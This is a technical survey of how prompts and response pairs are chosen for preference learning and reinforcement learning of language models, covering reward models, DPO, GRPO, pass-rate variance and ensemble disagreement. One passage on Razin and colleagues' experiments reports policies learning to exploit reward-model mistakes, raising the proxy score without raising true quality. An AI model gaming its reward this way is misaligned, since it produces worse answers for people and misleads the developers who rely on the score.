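# Selecting informative prompts for preference learning and reinforcement learning of language models

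## Preference learning, reinforcement learning and the choice of prompts

Prompt selection means choosing which questions and tasks, from a large stock called the prompt pool, to use for training a language model or collecting judgements about its answers. A prompt can be a customer's request, a maths problem or a programming task, and developers often have more prompts than they can use. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) observe in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that most practical systems for learning from human feedback draw prompts from the pool uniformly at random. Prompt selection instead chooses them by a score, on the theory that a model learns far more from some prompts than from others.

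A model that has only learned to continue web text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in stages called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides these stages into instruction tuning, where the model imitates written answers; preference fine-tuning, where it learns from comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks its answers. Choosing prompts for the last two stages raises problems that instruction tuning does not. Their training data includes answers that a model wrote, so a prompt's usefulness depends on the model as well as on the prompt.

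The amount of training data varies a lot. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million preference pairs and then only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training a separate specialist model for each domain with extensive reinforcement learning, then merging the specialists into one model at the end. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and each specialist needs its own prompts.

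### From preference labels to a reward model

Most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful, even though hardly anyone could write a formula for a tactful reply. A preference label records this kind of judgement. A person, or a model standing in for one, is given a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. A response here means one sampled answer, which papers also call a rollout or a completion.

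Labels are too slow to collect for every answer a model will ever give, so developers fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with its last layer exchanged for one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, links the scores to the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

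If the two responses have equal scores, the labeller picks $y_1$ with probability one half. If $y_1$ leads by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the observed labels, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over all labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair contributes a loss of about 0.05 when the reward model scores the chosen response 3 higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores the chosen response 3 lower.

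The formula depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as a lemma that reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The labels therefore do not determine whether a score of 4 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another, and a selection rule that compares raw scores across prompts needs some other justification.

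*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a large early use of such labels. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt were strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit, so they instead treated all pairs from one prompt as a single training item. Thirty-six pairs from one prompt are therefore much less useful for training than one pair from each of 36 prompts, and a count of "labels saved" can mean different things depending on whether the pairs come from the same prompt or different ones. The labels were also noisy, as two labellers from the training team agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

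### Two routes from labels to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning calls the model under training the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The action is a whole response. In the older of the two routes, the policy receives a prompt and samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Nobody labels anything at this stage, because the reward model now stands in for the labellers. In symbols, training maximises

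$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy at the start of training. This keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

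Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above and use the fact that its best solution has a known form: the reference probability of each response times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only differences within a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

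$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. A developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, has them labelled, and trains on the fixed set of pairs. The policy generates no text during training, which avoids much of the computation. Lambert calls DPO far simpler than reinforcement learning but reports that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out", though he admits the advantage is hard to quantify.

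### Verifiers and group-relative policy optimization

When answers can be checked, a program called a verifier can replace the reward model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes verifiers that may compare final answers for mathematics, run tests for code, or apply a parser to structured output. A verifier usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A prompt's success rate $p$, elsewhere called its "pass rate", is the probability that the current policy's response to it passes. Most filters for verifiable tasks are based on this rate.

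A raw reward is hard to learn from by itself. A pass on an easy problem is no news, while a pass on a hard one is, so algorithms compare each reward with a baseline. The long-standing choice, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization, GRPO, which drops that network and takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. One training step runs as follows:

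1. Draw a batch of prompts from the pool.
2. Sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every response with the reward model or the verifier.
4. Compute each response's advantage within its group.
5. Update the policy so that tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in responses with a negative advantage less so, with limits on how far one update can go.

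The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a maths problem and only the first passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The average squared deviation from the mean is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 for the pass and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failure. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including those in the sensible early steps of an attempt that went wrong at the end.

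Software that divides the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gives a standard deviation of 0.5 here, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and reward diversity, among the things that affect the estimate. It also includes a small constant that prevents division by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. The policy learns nothing from such a silent group. One variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation and would use advantages of 0.75 and −0.25.

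GRPO avoids the memory use of a second network but requires more sampling. Bay and Yearick report that 8 or 16 responses per prompt is common, while *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

### Prompts to label, pairs to label, prompts to train on

Papers on "data selection" for preference learning and reinforcement learning often conflate three decisions: which prompts to send to labellers, which responses to a given prompt the labellers should compare, and which prompts to use for reinforcement learning.

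Prompts for preference learning and reinforcement learning can be chosen separately, as they were for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, some of them written by the labellers. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, all from users of OpenAI's interface and none with a human label. A prompt can be a good choice for one dataset and a poor one for the other, because labels are most useful where the reward model is uncertain, and its scores on those same prompts may be a bad guide for training the policy. DPO removes this separation. It trains the policy only on the labelled pairs, so choosing what to label also determines what the policy learns from.

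The choice of response pairs has its own literature, which is relevant to prompt selection when one method chooses both the prompt and the pair. The algorithm of Das and colleagues does this. For every prompt in the pool, it finds the two responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain given the labels so far, then sends the labeller the prompt and pair with the greatest uncertainty. According to Das and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues (2023) chose the prompt and one of the two responses and picked the other response at random, Ji and colleagues (2024) chose responses for prompts as they arrived, and Muldrew and colleagues (2024) chose both prompts and responses.

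If a method that selects both prompts and response pairs beats a random baseline (the same training, with the same budget, on prompts drawn uniformly from the pool), the gain may come entirely from better pairs. To show that prompt selection contributes, an experiment has to compare the method with one that applies the same pair rule to randomly drawn prompts.

### The costs, and the two questions

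Selecting prompts is meant to reduce the number of labels and generated tokens that training needs. Das and colleagues call human preference data a "costly bottleneck", since clean judgements require some expertise from the labeller. They note that the selection problem is trivial if the budget covers every prompt in the pool. Labels are scarce in preference learning, but training with a verifier needs no preference labels, and the money goes into sampling responses instead. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 responses to each, so one pass over the pool requires about 9.2 million responses of up to 1,024 tokens. It updated the policy only once on each batch before sampling again.

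The first question about any selection rule is whether it saves these costs. The answer is not obvious, because a developer often has to sample responses to a prompt to find out that the prompt is not worth sampling. The total should include those tokens and the computing time of any extra reward models that the score requires.

The second question is whether a model trained on selected prompts learns the same things as one trained on random prompts, only sooner, or ends up behaving differently. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this question seriously. The researchers trained models on different sets of prompts with random rewards, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 regardless of the response. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open model, trained on 100 maths prompts, fell from 86% to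 about 32% on grade-school maths problems, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three abilities collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with strong maths training, reacted differently. Its maths scores rose when it was trained on a narrow set of maths prompts, despite the meaningless reward. When it was trained on a broad set of chat prompts, they barely changed on one benchmark and fell on another.

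The reward rule was the same in every run, so the difference comes from the prompts and from how each model initially responded to them. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from the prompts' subject matter, because the narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller, so the models saw each prompt many more times. Clay and colleagues say this repetition drove the policy towards answers it already favoured.

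## Why some prompts give more training signal than others

GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from prompts that the policy always solves or never solves. Most selection rules for verifiable tasks try to quantify the training signal from prompts that the policy sometimes solves, which can be calculated with basic probability theory. A similar calculation works for preference labels, where the uncertain outcome is the labeller's choice rather than the verifier's result.

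### The variance of pass/fail rewards

With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean reward equals the success rate $p$. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean. A pass lies $1-p$ above it and a fail lies $p$ below it, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

The variance $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.0475 at $p=0.05$ or $0.95$, and zero at $p=0$ or $1$. It depends on both the policy and the prompt. The same algebra problem can have almost no variance for a weak model, a lot for a better one, and almost none again for a strong one.

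A training step works with $G$ sampled responses and not with $p$ itself, so a group can be silent even though the prompt's variance is above zero. If the responses are independent, all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The probability that the group contains both outcomes is what remains:

$$U(p)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) call this the prompt's learnability in *ThinkPrior*. With $G=8$ and $p=0.5$, each of the two subtracted terms is $0.5^8\approx0.004$, so $U=0.992$. With $p=0.05$, the chance that all eight responses fail is $0.95^8\approx0.663$ and the chance that all eight pass is negligible, so $U=0.337$ and about two thirds of the groups give no training signal. The formula is symmetric, so $U(0.95)$ is also 0.337.

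The curve is very flat in the middle, and $U$ is still 0.90 at $p=0.25$. By this measure, a prompt with a success rate of 0.3 is nearly as good as one at 0.5, but one at 0.1 is much better than one at 0.01.

The average success rate of a pool is a poor predictor of how many groups will be silent. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, the average is 0.5 but every group is silent. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

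### What it costs to get both outcomes

Suppose a trainer keeps sampling one prompt until it has at least one pass and one fail. The first response passes with probability $p$, and the trainer then waits for a fail, which takes $1/(1-p)$ further responses on average. With probability $1-p$ the first response fails, and the wait for a pass takes $1/p$ further responses. Counting the first response and weighting each wait by its probability, the expected total is

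$$1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1.$$

That comes to 3 responses at $p=0.5$ and about 20 at $p=0.05$. The variance is in the denominator, so prompts with the least variance need the most responses to produce a comparison.

| Success rate $p$ | Variance $p(1-p)$ | $U(p)$, $G=8$ | $U(p)$, $G=16$ | Expected responses until both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 3 |
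| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.570 | 0.815 | 10.1 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.337 | 0.560 | 20.1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 100 |

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, derive this formula for the number of responses required by dynamic sampling, a technique from the DAPO algorithm. They describe DAPO as generating responses to a prompt until both outcomes appear. Sha and colleagues instead describe it as discarding silent groups and refilling the batch. If the refill comes from other prompts, the number of responses required depends on the pool. With 44% of groups silent, a trainer has to generate about 1.8 groups, or 14 responses, for every usable group of eight. The formula applies when the trainer keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets both outcomes. A trainer that moves on to other prompts will usually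 generate fewer responses for the hard ones.

### How strongly a mixed group changes the policy

In $U(p)$, a mixed group with one pass in eight counts as much as one with four. Whether that is right depends on how one measures the update. Sha and colleagues add up the squared advantages in a group and find that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the sum equal to $G-1$ in every mixed group (if the standard deviation is computed with $G-1$ in the denominator). The expected sum for a prompt is then $(G-1)\,U(p)$, which for a fixed $G$ depends only on the chance of a mixed group.

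Bay and Yearick get a different weighting. Call the direction in parameter space that makes a response more probable its gradient. They prove that GRPO's update for one prompt with $k$ passes is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the passing responses, $\bar s_-$ that of the failing ones, and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 for a single pass and 0.5 for an even split. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, has $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$, so the values are 0.11 and 0.25 and the even split counts for more than twice as much.

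Both results are correct. A sum of squared advantages ignores whether the updates from different responses point in the same direction. If the eight gradients were equally long and at right angles, the contrast $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ would be longer for a lopsided group, by exactly enough to cancel the smaller $\sigma$. If all passing responses shared one gradient and all failing responses another, the contrast would have the same length in every group, and an even split would produce the largest update. Real models presumably fall between these cases. Bay and Yearick call the standard deviation "exactly the size of the training update" in their abstract, but that is true only when the contrast has length one, as it does in their model with a single parameter per prompt. In that model, GRPO's average update at $p=0.05$ with eight responses is about a quarter of its average update at $p=0.5$.

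As groups grow, the average weight on a prompt approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO. *DisCO* (2025) derives the same two weights but considers them a defect, a "difficulty bias" that makes the algorithm neglect hard or easy questions, and compares GRPO with a variant without such a weight. The weights can therefore be a reason to choose prompts of middling difficulty or to change the algorithm. Reweighting does not help with silent groups, though, because all the responses in such a group receive the same reward.

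### Reward variance and the distance to the best policy

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, start from the end point of training instead. For a given prompt, they ask how far the best policy is from the initial one. "Best" means the optimum of the reward objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the same known solution that DPO uses. With pass/fail rewards, that solution multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. The KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimum works out as

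$$D=\log\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-\frac{p}{\beta}\;\approx\;\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}.$$

The approximation on the right is largest at $p=0.5$. At $p=0$ and $p=1$ the divergence is exactly zero, because all responses get the same reward and the initial policy is already optimal. Bae and colleagues treat the divergence as a measure of learnability and use the result to justify a difficulty filter. In their maths experiments, GRPO with the filter outperformed GRPO without it.

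They state the right-hand side as a lower bound on $D$, which is too strong. Their proof assumes that $1/\beta$ is much smaller than 1, so that the KL penalty is strong compared with the rewards, and it drops the higher-order terms. The bound fails with weaker penalties. Sha and colleagues use $\beta=0.04$ in some of their runs. At that value and $p=0.5$, the supposed lower bound is 78, while the exact divergence is 11.8. The exact divergence also no longer peaks at $p=0.5$, since it is 20.8 at $p=0.05$. When the penalty is weak, the optimal policy passes almost every time, so the initial policy is furthest from it on hard prompts. But a large divergence doesn't guarantee a strong training signal at the first step, and a policy that passes only 5% of the time gets few useful comparisons.

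The result also requires a KL penalty, as Bae and colleagues acknowledge, and Sha and colleagues run their main experiments without one. It suits learned rewards better than pass/fail rewards. If a reward model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence equals exactly $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ for any $\beta$. For pass/fail rewards, the direct argument about groups and gradients is a better reason to prefer middling success rates.

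### Learned rewards: an accurate model can still teach slowly

Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, so almost every group gives some training signal and $U(p)$ has no direct counterpart, but the variance of the scores still matters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its reward, raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the network and the length of the responses. The bound does not depend on the mean reward, so the gradient can be tiny even on a prompt where the policy does badly.

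If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, the scores provide little signal about which to favor. An excellent answer that the policy would give once in a million attempts barely affects the variance or the gradient. The standard deviation only sets an upper limit on the gradient, so a small standard deviation guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can still be small when the standard deviation is large.

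To see how common such prompts are, Razin and colleagues examined GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with near-zero reward spread and poor average reward, and reinforcement learning had little effect on them. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so each prompt's share stays as small as before. A short round of training the model to imitate written answers did help. On some datasets, imitating answers to 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them. So a prompt that gives no signal may still be worth keeping if training on a few demonstrations would let the model learn from it.

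In a later paper, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn the gradient bound into a statement about training time. To raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, training needs a time of at least the order of

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance falls by a factor of eight, this minimum time doubles. The minimum applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's own score. It does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of response pairs the model ranks in the right order. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the likely responses nearly the same score. The paper proves that training with such a perfectly accurate model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The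 proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the comparison between accurate and inaccurate models also assumes a policy with a separate parameter for every possible response.

The paper's experiment is closer to normal practice. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on instructions and used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on preference data labelled by ArmoRM, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the response pairs coming from the policy and the rest from an existing dataset. They made another reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order, so that it was perfectly accurate but had little variance. They then put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy for six epochs with each reward model separately, including ArmoRM itself.

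The five trained models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, and their reward variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The squeezed model ranked all pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.11, and the policy trained on it improved much more slowly. ArmoRM had a variance of 0.26. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the ArmoRM score. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated negatively with both, but this means little because there were only a handful of reward models, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate yet produce slow improvement. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the rise in the ArmoRM score,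 with a correlation of 0.94.

High reward variance can be harmful when the reward model is inaccurate. In longer runs with the imperfect reward models, the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested public reward models on several policies. The reward model with the highest variance on every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

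This evidence is about choosing a reward model for fixed prompts, whereas a prompt selector chooses prompts for a fixed reward model. Dropping low-variance prompts raises the average in the theorem, which lowers the minimum training time, but actual training may not be faster. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 4.00 and 4.02 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2. A small spread may therefore produce large advantages that reflect little more than noise in the reward model.

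### How much a preference label can teach

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Fisher information is a standard statistical measure of what one observation contributes to such a regression. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) defines it as the amount of information an observation carries about an unknown parameter.

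Let $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ be the score difference between two responses and $s=\sigma(d)$ the Bradley-Terry probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$. Let $Y$ be 1 if the labeller does and 0 if not. The log-probability of the label is $Y\log s+(1-Y)\log(1-s)$, and its slope with respect to $d$ is simply $Y-s$. The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

$$I(d)=s(1-s)^2+(1-s)s^2=s(1-s).$$

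The verifier calculation also applies to preference labels, with the labeller's choice replacing the pass or fail result. It gives 0.25 when the responses are tied, 0.197 when one leads by 1, and 0.045 when one leads by 3. Estimating $d$ with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 16 labels for tied responses and about 89 for a lead of 3. When the outcome is nearly certain, the label usually matches the model's prediction and adds little information about the size of the lead.

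A reward model has many parameters, so the information in a label also depends on how the two responses differ. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this information is the matrix $s(1-s)\,zz^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between the responses' feature vectors. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects comparisons by the determinant of this information, which favours non-trivial comparisons and responses that are spread out in feature space. Two identical responses are tied at $s=0.5$, but their label provides no information because $z$ is zero. A rule that selects only for ties will therefore tend to collect near-duplicates.

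*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) also notes that the best choice of comparisons depends on the parameters that the labels are used to estimate. In practice, $s$ comes from the current reward model, which may be wrong. If that model scores the worse response much higher, the formula gives the pair a low value, even though a label would reveal a serious mistake.

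Near-ties are the most informative comparisons under the formula, but their labels are the least reliable. Two independent labellers who both follow the Bradley-Terry model agree with probability $s^2+(1-s)^2$, which equals $1-2s(1-s)$, so agreement falls as information rises. They agree 91% of the time on a pair with a lead of 3 and only half the time on a tie. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so agreement should be lower when a selector picks close calls.

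The model already accounts for chance disagreement of this kind, which averages out with more labels, but bias does not average out. Suppose labellers like longer answers, which adds 0.5 to a longer answer's score. If the two answers are otherwise tied, this raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If the longer answer already leads by 3, its chance rises only from 95% to 97%. Labels on closely matched pairs are therefore the most sensitive to small differences in quality and also to small irrelevant differences. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that when language models are the labellers, their errors may balance out over an ordinary sample of comparisons but may no longer do so when active selection changes the sample.

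Careless mistakes remove proportionally less information from near-ties than from pairs with a clear winner. If a labeller accidentally chooses the wrong response on 10% of all pairs, a tied pair loses about a third of its information and a pair with a lead of 3 loses about three quarters. Random mistakes are therefore not a reason to avoid near-ties, which cause trouble when labellers' habits and biases decide the choice.

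The formula also measures uncertainty about the next label rather than about the reward. Two equally good responses stay at $s=0.5$ even after a thousand labels, so the formula still gives them a high score. This is one reason some methods use disagreement between several reward models. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, however, a prompt known to have $p=0.5$ is preferable to one whose $p$ is unknown. The known prompt gives a mixed group of eight with probability 0.992. If every value of $p$ is equally likely, the average probability under Sha and colleagues' formula is only 0.778, because the policy may solve the prompt nearly always or nearly never.

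### What the formulas leave out

These quantities measure the size of the signal from one prompt at one moment, regardless of whether that signal is correct. If a faulty verifier swapped every pass with every fail, $p$ would become $1-p$, and the variance, $U(p)$ and the expected cost would stay the same while the policy learned to give wrong answers. A maths problem with an error in its answer key can look like an ideal training prompt if the policy gives the same wrong answer half the time. The random rewards in Clay and colleagues' experiments had plenty of variance, and some of the models trained on them lost most of their maths ability.

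Prompts at $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$ have the same variance, the same $U(p)$ and the same expected compute, but the first mostly offers rare successes to reinforce, while the second mostly offers rare failures to discourage. Which is more useful depends on what the policy should learn, so it can't be determined from $p(1-p)$ alone.

The formulas also don't cover how training on one prompt affects the policy on others. Sha and colleagues point out that the policy gradient multiplies each advantage by a gradient whose direction and size depend on the response. Two hundred variations on one algebra exercise can each have $p=0.5$ and all push the policy in nearly the same direction, so the rest add little after the first few. The selector Sha and colleagues built more than halved the share of silent groups early in training, but without a clear gain in final accuracy. The formulas' values also go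 out of date, because every successful update changes $p$ for the prompt that produced it and for similar prompts.

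## Picking prompts for labelling where reward models disagree

A reward model can give two responses an even chance of being preferred for two reasons. Labellers may be split over them, or the reward model may have been trained on too few similar pairs to predict which one labellers prefer. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels and remains however many labels a developer collects, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. A single reward model can't separate the two because it outputs only one probability.

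Developers can try to find prompts worth labelling by training several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same labels. The models should give the same answer when the labels settle a question, but their answers are likely to differ when the models have to extrapolate. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed using such disagreement to choose examples in 1992, under the name query by committee.

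### The procedure

1. Train several reward models on the labels collected so far, each with its own random seed and usually its own random sample of the labels.
2. Sample two or more responses from the current policy for each candidate prompt.
3. Score every response with every reward model, and convert the score differences into each model's probability that one response beats the other.
4. Compute how much these probabilities differ between models, averaging over pairs if a prompt has several.
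5. Send the prompts with the highest disagreement to the labellers.
6. Add the new labels, retrain all the reward models, and start again with responses from the updated policy.

The third step uses probabilities because preference labels don't determine the offset of each prompt's scores, so each reward model can learn a different one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the median or minimum score across models meaningless. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A selector that compares probabilities doesn't need this correction, because the offset cancels.

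Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute. A variant that needs less puts several "reward heads", final layers that turn a network's internal features into a score, on one shared network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) spent 51 hours on four GPUs training a reward model from Gemma-2B, a small open language model. They then froze the network, added nine more heads, and trained all ten heads in another 7 hours. The ten heads have 20,480 parameters in total. On four sets of benchmark prompts, the ten scores for a single response had a median variance above 3. The score differences between responses also varied a lot across heads, so prompt offsets can't fully explain the variance.

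The heads share a frozen network, so they can disagree only about how to weigh the features it computes, and Banerjee and colleagues overstate their independence by describing them as ten independently trained models. If those features don't encode whether a citation is genuine, a fake one can't make the heads disagree. Some of the spread may also be left over from the random starting weights. With the reported learning rate and number of steps, the optimiser could move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most, which is about the size of a typical starting weight in a layer this wide. If so, longer training on the same labels would reduce the disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to make policy training more cautious, but don't test it for choosing what to label.

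### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the variance of the models' probabilities for a pair. Another is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011 as BALD. It uses the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability $p$,

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0 for a certain outcome and $\ln 2\approx0.693$ for a fair coin. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If $J$ reward models give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_J$ with mean $\bar p$, the score is

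$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}H(p_j).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label when the developer has no reason to trust one model over another. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the developer knew which model was right. Their difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right.

Suppose two reward models both give the first response a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The mean is 0.5, so the first term is 0.693. Each model's own entropy is also 0.693, so the score is zero. Because both models make the same prediction, neither possible label would be evidence for one model over the other.

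If one model instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the mean is still 0.5 and the first term still 0.693, but each model's own entropy is only 0.325, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If the labeller prefers the first response, the probability that the first model is right rises from 50% to 90%. The uncertainty about which model is right then falls from 0.693 to 0.325, a drop equal to the score.

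| Model A | Model B | Mean $\bar p$ | $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ | Variance of the probabilities | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.102 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.148 |

A rule based only on the average prediction treats a pair to which two reward models assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 the same as one to which they assign 0.9 and 0.1. Variance and mutual information both distinguish these cases, and they usually rank pairs similarly. For small disagreements, the mutual information is approximately the variance divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so it gives more weight to a disagreement in which one model's probability is close to 0 or 1.

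Both measures rely on the ensemble covering the range of answers compatible with the labels. If every model makes the same mistake, they can all give 0.9 to the wrong response, and the score is zero.

### Early results with robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used disagreement between reward models to choose which pairs of clips a person should compare. The clips, each one to two seconds long, showed a policy controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and the person picked the better of the two. The team trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions had the highest variance.

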